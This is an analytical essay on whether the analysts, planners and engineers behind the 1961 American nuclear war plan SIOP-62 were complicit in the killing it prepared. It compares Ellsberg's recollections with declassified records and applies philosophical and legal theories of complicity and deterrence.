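# Moral responsibility of people who work on weapons plans they expect could kill millions

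## The 1961 American nuclear war plan and the people who worked on it

The moral responsibility of weapons workers concerns what people owe when they help prepare killing that someone else would order. The question became pressing in the Cold War, when analysts, scientists, engineers and officers worked on weapons and war plans that they expected could kill millions. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, which a person acquires by helping with or joining in a wrong that someone else commits. The principal is the person or body that decides on the wrong and carries it out. A contributor is anyone whose work helps a plan or weapon exist or function.

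In December 1960, military planners completed the first American plan for general nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. One contributor was Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force. He is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, ten years later.

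In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg, who had just turned 30, read a single sheet in the White House that was marked for the president's eyes only. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) explains that Robert Komer, a national security aide, showed it to him because he had drafted the question it answered. The White House, in President Kennedy's name, had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general war. They replied with a graph, a straight line rising from 275 million deaths within hours to 325 million after six months.

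Ellsberg had expected no usable answer, because Air Force planning officers had told him that nobody had ever worked out how many people the plan would kill. He hoped that failing to answer would embarrass the Chiefs and give the secretary of defense some leverage over the plan. The Chiefs replied within a week. He then drafted a second question, about deaths everywhere else, and received a table showing roughly 100 million in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in countries such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan. He put the total at about 600 million, all from American weapons and not counting deaths from Soviet retaliation.

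### How far the documents bear him out

These numbers depend on Ellsberg's memory. He published this account 48 years after the event, and the graph printed with it is a redrawing. In 2011, the National Security Archive, a group that gets secret records released, published *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* on its blog, Unredacted. A footnote in the post mentions his estimate, but the footnote's source is his own memoir.

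Other papers can be used as a check. The post's main find is a June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs, written during the Berlin crisis. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a top-secret White House memorandum, summarised SIOP-62 with its casualty tables. Carl Kaysen was a Harvard economist on the staff of McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports figures that the historian Fred Kaplan took from Navy files in 1981, before the Navy closed them again.

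| Source | Soviet Union and China | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, from memory | 275 million at once, 325 million in six months | about 100 million |
| June 1961 report, in Unredacted | 108 million and 104 million | 2.6 million in Poland |
| Kaysen | 54% and 16% of the population | 4.0 million |
| Kaplan, in Burr | 285 million, and 40 million injured | no figure |

The June report contains an error, since 54 percent of the 217 million people it assumed for the Soviet Union is 117 million, not 108 million. With either figure, the Soviet and Chinese dead total between 210 and 225 million. Kaysen noted that the Soviet casualties covered only the first 72 hours, so one would expect a higher count at six months. Kaplan's total is within 4 percent of the 275 million that Ellsberg remembered. Kaplan's dead and injured together total 325 million, which may be a coincidence. For the Soviet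 Union and China, the records therefore support the scale of what Ellsberg says he read.

Ellsberg's worldwide total of 600 million deaths rests on his recollection alone, and his figure for Eastern Europe is the weakest part of it. Kaysen's table equates 4.0 million casualties in the Eastern European satellites with 4 percent of their people, which implies a population of around 100 million. Ellsberg's figure would mean that nearly all of them would have died. The table counts only strikes by forces committed to the SIOP and omits later deaths from fallout, which explains some of the gap but probably not a factor of 25.

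### How the plan worked

Before 1960 each major command made its own nuclear plans, and several often aimed at the same targets. President Eisenhower wanted a single plan, and he ordered a study of whether American forces should aim at military targets, cities and industry, or a combination called the "optimum mix". Study No. 2009 concluded that only the mix would let the United States prevail. Eisenhower approved it in February 1960 despite his worry about excess. When he later received a report on the finished plan, he said, according to Burr, that it frightened the devil out of him.

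A joint staff in Omaha, under General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), turned the policy into a plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the script of Kennedy's September 1961 briefing, describes how. The staff began with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many were close enough together for one large bomb to destroy several, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. At full strength, 2,244 aircraft and missiles would carry 3,267 weapons to those points. Other documents give slightly different totals. Kaysen gave 1,077 aim points and 3,423 weapons, and an official history gives 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union.

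The planners assigned three weapons to each aim point partly because they expected many to fail. In Kaysen's summary, the average weapon had a 56.8 percent chance of reaching its target and going off. If weapons fail independently, two give an 81 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and three give 92 percent. The average across the plan was 87 percent. As a result, many places would be hit two or three times, which critics inside the government called overkill. The plan's standard for damage also increased the number of weapons. Burr reports that, by the plan's criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked Nagasaki itself.

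The plan was for a single attack, in which the alert force would leave first and everything else would follow as crews got it ready, with no reserve except bombers that made it home. The plan contained 14 or 16 "options", depending on the document, but an option only specified how many aircraft and missiles were ready at a given hour. Ellsberg describes three ways the war might start: an American first strike growing out of a conventional fight, an American strike to pre-empt a seemingly imminent Soviet attack, and retaliation after a Soviet surprise attack. The target list was essentially the same for each, although according to the briefing to Kennedy, ballistic missiles had alternative targets for retaliation and for pre-emption. China was on the list whether or not it had any part in the war. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected at the time that the plan made no distinction between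 Communist countries at war with the United States and those at peace with it.

On paper, a president could have ordered less than the full attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that he could withhold strikes on the Eastern European satellites, except those on air defences, or even order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But they said the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that a partial attack carried "grave risks", because the waves of the attack depended on each other and the staff had no quick way to rework the plan once an order had gone out.

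The plan's purpose was to deter attacks, including non-nuclear ones, by threatening a response that the attacker would find unacceptable. If Soviet troops seized West Berlin and NATO could not drive them out, the United States might respond with a nuclear first strike. Ellsberg says that the Joint Chiefs thought general war was most likely to begin this way. Kaysen read SIOP-62 as essentially a plan for retaliation. The two accounts are compatible because there was no other plan, so a first strike would have had to use SIOP-62 too. Kaysen asked whether killing more than half the Soviet population was an appropriate next step after a failed three-division attack into East Germany.

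His alternative was counterforce, which meant targeting the enemy's weapons and bases instead of its cities. He sketched a raid in which about 41 bombers would fly in low and hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, and he guessed that it would kill 500,000 to a million Soviet people. The raid depended on assumptions about surprise that he admitted nobody had tested. SIOP-62 was already mostly counterforce in a sense, since about 800 of its roughly 1,000 aim points were military. But many bases were next to cities, and fallout could drift into populated areas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that sparing the cities would have "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

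### The contributors and what they could know

The target planners in Omaha, most of them SAC officers, did the most direct work. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes how analysts grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands", chose where on each island the bomb should fall, and wrote a timing sheet for every bomber and missile so that American weapons would not destroy one another on the way to their targets. SAC had won the job partly by boasting of its computers, but a Navy inquiry found that computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting, and people did the rest by hand.

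The planners knew that they were aiming at cities. In Kaysen's summary, the full force would strike 295 urban-industrial complexes in the Soviet Union and 78 in China. Common Dreams' *Declassified Cold War Files Show Disturbing Nuclear Targeting of Population Centers* (2015) reported that an earlier SAC study of the weapons it would need by 1959 had a target category called "population". The officers who told Ellsberg that nobody had calculated the total deaths seem to have believed it, but they were wrong. Early in 1960, before the Omaha staff existed, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted that prevailing as Study No. 2009 defined it meant killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. A planner could thus know his own part in detail without knowing the total, while men above him knew it.

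Some insiders objected because of what they knew about the plan. Kistiakowsky found the overkill appalling, Army and Navy leaders complained of excessive destruction and fallout, and a few members of the Omaha staff thought the target list was too long. General Power decided to continue under the existing guidance.

Damage modellers estimated the percentages of floor space that bombs would destroy and of people they would kill. They were the contributors best placed to see the total death toll, but their methods made the estimate too low. The casualty tables for the Soviet Union and China covered only the first 72 hours, assumed a 60 percent shielding factor against fallout, and included deaths from blast and fallout but not fire. Ellsberg, relying on the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, says that fire was deliberately left out on the ground that it was harder to predict, and that counting it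 would have doubled the dead to a billion or more. The omission was serious, but the death toll could not have doubled in the Soviet Union, where the models already estimated that 54 percent of the population would die. The modellers also could not have included nuclear winter, the collapse of harvests under smoke from burning cities, because scientists did not calculate it until 1982–83.

Weapons designers, some of them at RAND, knew what a single bomb would do but probably knew much less about where it would fall. Officials had created a special secrecy category for the SIOP, Extremely Sensitive Information, to confine it to people who needed it for their work, and a physicist refining a warhead had no obvious need for the target list. Designers still thought about the worst case. In 1982 Ellsberg asked Edward Teller, co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, whether such weapons could kill everyone.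 Teller, meaning to reassure him, said this was impossible because they could not kill "more than a quarter of the earth's population".

The RAND analysts worked further from the bombs but often knew more about the overall plan. In 1959 and 1960 Ellsberg toured American command posts in the Pacific for a Navy study of how orders to use nuclear weapons would be transmitted. On Okinawa he touched a hydrogen bomb and felt that it was warm. He learned that Eisenhower had secretly given theatre commanders authority to launch if they lost contact with Washington, and that the Pacific commander had passed the same authority further down. He briefed Bundy on this in January 1961. For much of that year he was on loan to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he drafted new guidance for the war plan. His research needed clearances above Top Secret, according to *Nuclear War Planning & Study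 of Crises*, a page on his website.

It is hard to say whether work on better control over nuclear orders does more good or harm, because such control makes an accidental war less likely but also makes the forces more likely to carry out the plan once a president gives the order.

### What Ellsberg believed in 1961

By his own account, Ellsberg was neither a pacifist nor a critic of deterrence, and he had been working urgently to ensure that enough American forces would survive a surprise attack to strike back. The reason for the work was a belief that the Soviets led in missiles, which he shared with all his colleagues when he joined RAND and which he calls a delusion in *Extended Biography*. He loved RAND for its intellectual energy and, according to UMass Amherst's *Ellsberg at RAND*, for the feeling that he and his colleagues were serving humanity. He turned against deterrence itself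 only in the late 1960s and 1970s, according to UMass Amherst's *Nuclear Weapons*.

He says that the graph nevertheless struck him at once as a picture of "evil beyond any human project that had ever existed". But he knew many of the planners, including colonels he consulted by day and drank beer with in the evening, and he thought them capable, conscientious and patriotic, no worse than their counterparts in Moscow. It frightened him that people like that had drawn up the plan and reported its expected effects to the president without embarrassment, and he concluded that they would also carry it out if ordered. He wrote this account decades later, when he was a campaigner against nuclear weapons, so hindsight may have influenced its tone, though such a campaigner is unlikely to have invented his earlier acceptance of deterrence.

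In a well-known story, Ellsberg and a colleague at RAND turned down its pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect. Ellsberg's own account supports the part about him. A profile on the history site Bunk, drawing on his memoir, reports that he and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world", and that he doubted their success so much that he did not pay into an "extremely generous" retirement plan. The colleague's refusal remains unconfirmed. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers* reports that most of his RAND colleagues, like him, expected some armed conflict between the superpowers within a decade.

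Ellsberg worked on a war plan, thought that war was likely, and did not want anyone to carry the plan out. As far as he could tell, the leaders didn't want that either. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that no president of either country had ever decided to wipe out life on earth, but that all of them had been willing to threaten it and prepare for it. The bombers still stood ready, and their crews rehearsed every day. What are the obligations of someone who helps with a plan that everyone intends never to carry out, but that the people in charge of it would carry out if ordered?

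## What makes a contributor complicit

Theories of complicity disagree about what makes a helper complicit in someone else's wrong. Some philosophers think the help must have had an effect. Others think the helper need only have meant to take part. On one influential account, how complicit a helper is depends on several factors. The people who worked on SIOP-62 are a hard case for all these theories, because most of them could truthfully have said that the plan would have existed without them, and because no president ever carried it out.

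### Help that makes a difference

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argued that complicity is always causal. In his view, principals and helpers both change the world, but helpers do so through what a principal does. A man who pays a hitman to kill his enemy causes the death, but only the hitman is the killer. Gardner thought this distinction matters morally because people answer directly for their own acts, but answer for other people's acts only to the extent that they contributed to them.

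An accomplice's help must therefore contribute to the wrong. Someone who shouts encouragement that a burglar never hears has tried to become an accomplice and failed, although the attempt may itself be wrong. But the help does not have to be necessary. Suppose a man lends a burglar tools, and the burglar uses them although he could have broken in without them. In Gardner's view, the lender has contributed to the burglary that took place and has to justify that. He can cite the burglary that would have happened without his tools in his defence only if preventing it was one of his reasons for lending them.

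Gardner's account counts help even when the principal did not need it, which makes the account stricter than it first looks but leaves unclear how slight the help can be. The cook who fed the planning staff in Omaha and the clerk who ordered their paper both affected the planners' work in some small way. Gardner's only test is whether the assistance really assisted, and it is hard to see how that test could clear the cook but still find a junior planner complicit when a colleague would have picked the same targets the next day.

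### Why responsibility seems to vanish in large groups

So many people in an organisation contribute to a decision that each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that individual officials are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet that description at once, and the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of another. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is highest in the hierarchy, because senior officials often neither know nor control what their subordinates do. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the person who pushed a policy the same as the person who fought it.

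Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a more extreme case. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

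Parfit denied that this excuses them. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. Even if a thousand unnoticeable changes could not add up to agony, and some press must therefore make a difference that the victim feels, that would not help the torturers. Each would run the risk that his own press was pivotal, meaning that it alone changed the outcome.

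Parfit applied the same reasoning to two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. SIOP-62 had the same structure. If all three weapons assigned to a city had exploded, each crew could have said that the city would have burned even without its bomb.

### Joining in

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, built his theory of complicity around the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the raid was so heavy that no single crew changed whether the city burned. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) bases responsibility on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, each airman could tell the survivors that he had not caused their suffering. The chapter *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) treats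 everyone who took part in the raid as implicated in the firestorm, because they bombed the city together. Under his principle, a person is accountable for what the group does "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*).

Accountability here does not require punishment. The same post lists what such an airman owes that someone at home in Iowa that night does not: regret, memory, confession, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war.

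Kutz's account also misses some contributors. He imagines two men who plan to rob a bank. They recruit a driver, who knows that he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and they buy a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the buyer's police record but did not. The robbers kill a guard. The driver intended to do his part in a robbery, but the dealer intended only to sell a gun, so he had no participatory intention, even though his carelessness made the robbery possible. Kutz has to add a separate treatment of complicity without participation to cover people like the dealer.

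For weapons workers, the larger difficulty is defining the joint project. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND would have said they were taking part in preventing a war, while a critic would say they were taking part in preparations to kill hundreds of millions of people. Both descriptions are true, and a participant who thinks only about the first is still taking part in the second. Similarly, an airman who thought of himself as shortening the war still took part in burning Dresden. His case differs from the planner's, though, because his bombs were actually being dropped.

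*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests a rival view, that professionals can be complicit, whatever they had in mind, because their role depends on the principles of the organisation they serve. This fits the officers in Omaha well, since nobody could do that job properly without accepting the rule that cities were targets. It fits outside consultants less well, because their role commits them less to the client's principles.

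### A graded account

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) treats blame for complicity as a matter of degree. A later summary with the same title (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) distinguishes complicity from two other cases. People who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose conduct could not have affected the wrong, such as a person who pardons it when it is wholly in the past, is not complicit. Complicity lies between these cases and requires a contribution that is causal "or potentially causal". On this account, a second assassin who waits in reserve and never fires is complicit, whereas Gardner would first ask whether his presence did anything to help or encourage the one who fired.

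The formula, as it appears in the blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong, not the character of the person who commits it, so a helper can be more to blame than the principal. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does so. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

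Helpers' responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, whether they knew that they were contributing, and whether they knew that what they contributed to was wrong. For the two knowledge conditions, it is enough that they could and should have known. If any of the three conditions is missing altogether, the helpers bear no responsibility and deserve no blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame for it.

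The size of the contribution depends partly on how close it was to the harm, whether the helper could have reversed it, and whether the helper wrote the plan or only followed it, but mainly on its centrality. Lepora and Goodin take all the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and define centrality as the share of the total in which the help is essential. If a burglar is equally likely to enter through the door or the window, supplying a stolen door key has a centrality of one half.

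A helper who shares the principal's purpose is more to blame, but one who does not share it can still be blameworthy, because the first half of the formula can be above zero. This blame is only provisional. Someone who helps a warlord in order to feed starving people may be right to do so, but Lepora and Goodin insist that he has still contributed to a wrong.

The formula needs two repairs. Its second half should include badness, because otherwise sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. The formula should also be applied only to people who contributed, because it would give a positive score to someone who shared the purpose but contributed nothing, and Lepora and Goodin say that such a person is not complicit. With those repairs, it is the most useful of the three accounts for comparing contributors, because Gardner and Kutz are mainly concerned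 with who is complicit at all.

### Knowledge and purpose in law

Courts have had to decide whether a helper must share the principal's aim to be complicit, or only know about it. The question depends on the difference between foreseen harm, which a person expects but does not aim at, and intended harm, which they aim at as an end or a means.

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm, for supplying the poison gas that the SS used to murder prisoners in concentration camps. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, gives the charge as supplying the gas "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used", and the prosecution did not have to prove that the men wanted anyone to die.

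Zyklon B had both beneficial and destructive uses. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that ordinarily killed lice and other vermin in barracks, ships and clothing. In a sworn statement published by the National Archives, he said that his firm had the sole right to supply the gas east of the Elbe. That area included Auschwitz, which the prosecutor said was receiving nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Karl Weinbacher, the second-in-command, ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for as many as 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician.

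Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. By Sehm's account, the leaders told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic and proposed using prussic acid instead, and Tesch suggested the method the firm used on vermin and offered to train SS men in it. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer also argued that, even if Tesch had known something, supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime.

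No direct evidence showed what Weinbacher knew. The Judge Advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said that the case against him rested on the "general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". The prosecution argued that Weinbacher, a competent businessman who earned a commission on profits, must have noticed how much gas Auschwitz was buying. His lawyer answered that killing even a million people took very little gas compared with delousing, so the deliveries would not have looked strange.

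The court acquitted Drosihn but convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, whom the British hanged. The report gives no reasons for the verdicts, but the Judge Advocate had asked whether Drosihn could influence or prevent the deliveries. If he could not, the Judge Advocate thought, knowing how the SS used the gas would not make him guilty. Drosihn was probably acquitted because the court thought he had no such influence, though it may also have believed him when he said he did not know. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that nobody was prosecuting Sehm or the firm's stenographers, who by their own testimony had known about the killing and stayed silent. They worked for the firm but had no control over the gas.

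American law usually requires more than knowledge. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold counterfeit money to a buyer, who resold it. Judge Learned Hand held that the first seller was not an accomplice to the final buyer's crime, because an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and the seller had no stake in what happened to the notes after he sold them. Under this standard, Tesch could still have been guilty if the court believed Sehm, since suggesting a method of murder and offering to teach it is much more than selling. Weinbacher would probably have gone free, because the evidence showed only that he wanted to sell gas. Both standards still exist in international law. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who knowingly helped, while the statute of the International Criminal Court requires that helpers act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

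Whether the contributors to SIOP-62 were complicit depends mostly on whether the standard is knowledge or purpose. The officers who chose aim points in cities knew what the bombs would do there, but presumably few of them wanted the bombs dropped. They would all be complicit under a standard of knowledge, but most would not be under a standard of purpose. Neither standard accounts for the fact that the people Tesch helped to kill were already dead when the court convicted him, whereas SIOP-62 was never carried out.

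### When the killing has not happened

Nobody carried out SIOP-62, so nobody is complicit in the deaths of 300 million people. This follows from Gardner's view that helping with a killing that never happens is at most an attempt to help. Oddly, the view also implies that if a war had broken out in 1961, every target planner in Omaha would have become complicit in the largest killing in history without doing anything more. One may accept this as luck, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has killed nobody. But the view doesn't help a planner decide whether to take the job.

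Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, someone who tries to help another person commit a crime is guilty of an attempt even if that person never commits it. But the helper must have the purpose of bringing the crime about, and most weapons workers lacked that purpose.

Wrongs that had already happened in 1961 are a more promising basis for complicity. One candidate is exposing people to risk. By keeping bombers on alert under a plan like SIOP-62, the American government exposed people in Russia, China, Poland and Finland to a chance of death through miscalculation, accident or escalation. If that was wrong, the government committed the wrong each day, whether or not war came, and contributors were complicit so far as they raised the risk.

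But some contributors lowered the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan would kill 300 million people and that each year there was a one in a thousand chance of someone carrying it out. The expected toll is then 300,000 deaths a year. An analyst who makes the orders more secure and cuts that chance by a tenth lowers the expected toll to 270,000. But if the same work also helps more bombers receive their orders in a war, so that the plan would kill 340 million, the expected toll rises to 306,000. The analyst would have to know the size of both effects to tell whether his work reduced the expected toll, and nobody in 1961 had good figures for either. On a causal account, his complicity in the risk depends on the combined effect, whereas on Kutz's account it depends on what he meant to take part in, and the combined effect matters only to whether he was justified.

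The other candidate is the leaders' conditional intention to kill if something else happened, such as an attack on West Berlin. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to intend something terrible in order never to have to do it. If it is wrong, it is no less wrong because the condition is unlikely. The law of conspiracy is a rough parallel, since people who agree to commit a murder can be guilty of conspiracy even if the murder never takes place.

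Planners are much closer to the wrong if it lies in the intention to attack rather than in the attack itself. A president cannot seriously intend an attack that nobody has prepared. The people who drew up target lists and timing sheets and taught crews their routes therefore made that intention possible, as well as helping with an attack that might happen later. Hardly any contributors aimed to kill Russians, and as far as Ellsberg could tell, neither did the leaders. But nearly all contributors shared the leaders' purpose of threatening to kill Russians, because they believed in deterrence. The excuse that they never wanted the plan used therefore works only if the wrong is the killing rather than the threat.

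### Three contributors compared

Three hypothetical people worked for the American government in 1961. One estimated how many people the war plan, SIOP-62, would kill, one wrote the guidance that told the planners what kinds of targets to choose, and one designed radar to warn of a missile attack. The assumption here is that keeping SIOP-62 ready was wrong, and that it was worse the more likely the plan was to be used.

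| Contributor | Gardner | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatality modeller | Complicit if planners used his estimates | Complicit if he worked as part of the planning effort | Well informed, but marginal to the plan |
| Author of targeting guidance | Complicit | Complicit | Most to blame of the three |
| Radar engineer | Complicit in readiness to retaliate | Depends on the project he meant to join | Less informed, and central only to retaliation |

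On Gardner's account, whether the modeller is complicit depends on what other people did with his numbers. If planners used them to decide how many weapons a city needed, he helped to make the plan. If the numbers went only to a White House aide who wanted to show that the plan was excessive, the modeller did not help the plan and may have hindered it. Kutz would hold a modeller on the planning staff accountable even if nobody opened his tables, because he meant to do his part in making the plan. A modeller who worked for the White House aide would not be accountable on that ground, because he had joined a different project.

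On all three accounts, the case is strongest against the person who wrote the guidance. His words affected every target through the people who applied them, and he could not have written them without meaning to shape the plan. He may have wanted to spare the cities, which Gardner would treat as a possible justification for his contribution. Kutz would still count him as a participant, because he was helping to make a war plan, even if a less deadly one. Lepora and Goodin would add that he made the plan instead of only following it. They might judge him less central if someone else would have written much the same guidance, but Gardner allows that consideration only as part of a justification.

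The radar engineer is the hardest to place. His warning would let bombers take off before Soviet missiles arrived, so he helped keep the force ready to retaliate. The same warning could make leaders less afraid of a surprise attack and less tempted to strike first. But it could also be false, as in October 1960, when the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. An engineer who thought of his work as air defence may never have meant to take part in a nuclear attack, and because of official secrecy he probably didn't know the targets. For Lepora and Goodin, his complicity then depends on what he should have found out. Even without seeing the target list, he could have worked out that a warning system for a nuclear force supported the use of nuclear weapons.

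The radar's centrality depends on how likely each of Ellsberg's three routes to war was. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the war would begin with a Soviet surprise attack, and a 70 percent chance that the United States would strike first in one of the other two ways. If the radar was essential only after a surprise attack, its centrality is 0.3.

The values for the other factors here are guesses, but they show how the formula behaves. Badness is 1 for all three people. The modeller gets 0.9 for responsibility and 0.1 for contribution, the author 0.9 and 0.8, and the engineer 0.5 and 0.3. If none of them shared the leaders' purpose, the author scores 0.72 overall, the engineer 0.15 and the modeller 0.09. If the wrong is instead the threat itself, and each gets 0.5 for sharing the purpose of deterrence, the author's score rises to 1.17, the modeller's to 0.54 and the engineer's to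 0.40. The modeller now scores higher than the engineer, although neither has acted differently, because the modeller better understood what he was supporting.

Whoever wrote the guidance is the most complicit either way, but only if keeping the plan ready was wrong. Most contributors in 1961 would have denied that it was, because they believed readiness was what was preventing the war.

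## The argument that preparing for nuclear war prevents it

If readiness was preventing a nuclear war, the people who kept SIOP-62 ready were saving lives. Most contributors would have defended their work roughly this way, and it is a serious defence. When two hostile powers have nuclear weapons and neither can destroy all of the other's, each will attack only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and nothing it could gain is worth its own cities. But the threat of retaliation has to be credible, and bombers without targets, orders or trained crews would deter nobody. A target planner who resigned on moral grounds would therefore weaken the threat slightly and make nuclear war slightly more likely.

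In 1955 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". Finnis quotes the line in *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation* before rejecting nuclear deterrence. People who worked on the weapons still defend it. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, collected essays by practitioners in *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads. He writes in the introduction that the scientists and engineers who maintain the weapons have a duty to protect and a duty to help create conditions for eliminating the weapons safely.

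Michael May, a former director of the laboratory, argues in the same collection that deterrence, together with alliances and American help in rebuilding Europe and Japan, prevented nuclear war through decades of confrontation, and that Western Europe, Japan and South Korea became or stayed democratic. He calls it "the best we can do under present circumstances". He also admits that the policy holds whole populations hostage and exposes them to a mistaken decision or an accident. He does not consider deterrence immoral in itself, but thinks it is moral only if governments also work towards a world that no longer needs it. He thinks the United States failed to do this after the Cold War, when it could have built a security arrangement that included Russia.

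### When a plan saves lives

The defence depends on a comparison between two expected death tolls. A plan saves lives in expectation only if

(chance of war with the plan × deaths with it) < (chance of war without it × deaths without it)

The plan must therefore cut the chance of war by a larger factor than it raises the number of deaths if war comes. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people without the plan and 600 million with it. The plan then has to cut the chance of war to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be. If the chance without it is 2 percent a year, the expected toll is 2 million deaths a year, and the plan breaks even if it lowers the chance to a third of 1 percent. If it lowers the chance only to half of 1 percent, war is a quarter as likely, but the expected toll rises to 3 million a year.

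The result depends heavily on whether "without the plan" means having no nuclear weapons, as defenders usually assume, or having a less destructive plan, which the United States could also have adopted. May concedes that the Cold War arsenals grew to more than ten times what deterrence probably required. He attributes this to domestic politics, the need to deter a conventional attack in Europe, and uncertainty about how much was enough. If he is right, a much smaller force would have prevented war about as well, and the larger one fails the condition because it would have killed more people in a war without making war less likely. The defence is then much stronger for someone who made sure that a few bombers would survive an attack than for someone who assigned a third bomb to a town.

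### Kavka's paradoxes

Even a plan that saves lives works by way of a conditional intention to kill innocent people. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked whether it can be right to form such an intention. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation knows that it would be wrong to retaliate. Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions:

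1. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if an extremely harmful and unjust offence occurs, because otherwise he cannot prevent the offence.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is about as large as the offence or smaller.
4. If the offence happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

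Most people accept what Kavka named the Wrongful Intentions Principle: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." If a man sets out to murder someone, but that person dies of heart failure before he arrives, we think he is as bad as a murderer. The same seems true of conditional intentions. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly better because the insult never comes.

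Kavka countered this with the assumption that, when a great many lives are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that others would suffer serious injustice if they didn't and that the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He worded it narrowly so that people who think killing the innocent is always wrong could accept it too. In a special deterrent situation, forming the intention to retaliate passes this test, because it will probably prevent a catastrophe and will probably never lead to any killing. Retaliating fails the test, so it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out.

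He explained the paradox by the purpose of deterrent intentions. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results, so the intention matters only because it leads to the act. An intention to retaliate itself changes what the adversary does, and if it works, the retaliation never happens. A leader can form this intention without wanting to kill anyone, accepting some risk of killing in order to prevent a disaster.

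Two further paradoxes follow. A rational and good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, since he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It might then be right for him to corrupt himself by becoming someone who would take revenge. Kavka mentions that a defender can also hand control to people known to want revenge, or to a machine. Contributors built and rehearsed a milder version of this, a command system full of officers trained to obey a launch order. If Kavka is right, one contributor's job may have been to make sure a launch order would succeed, even though he hoped nobody would give it.

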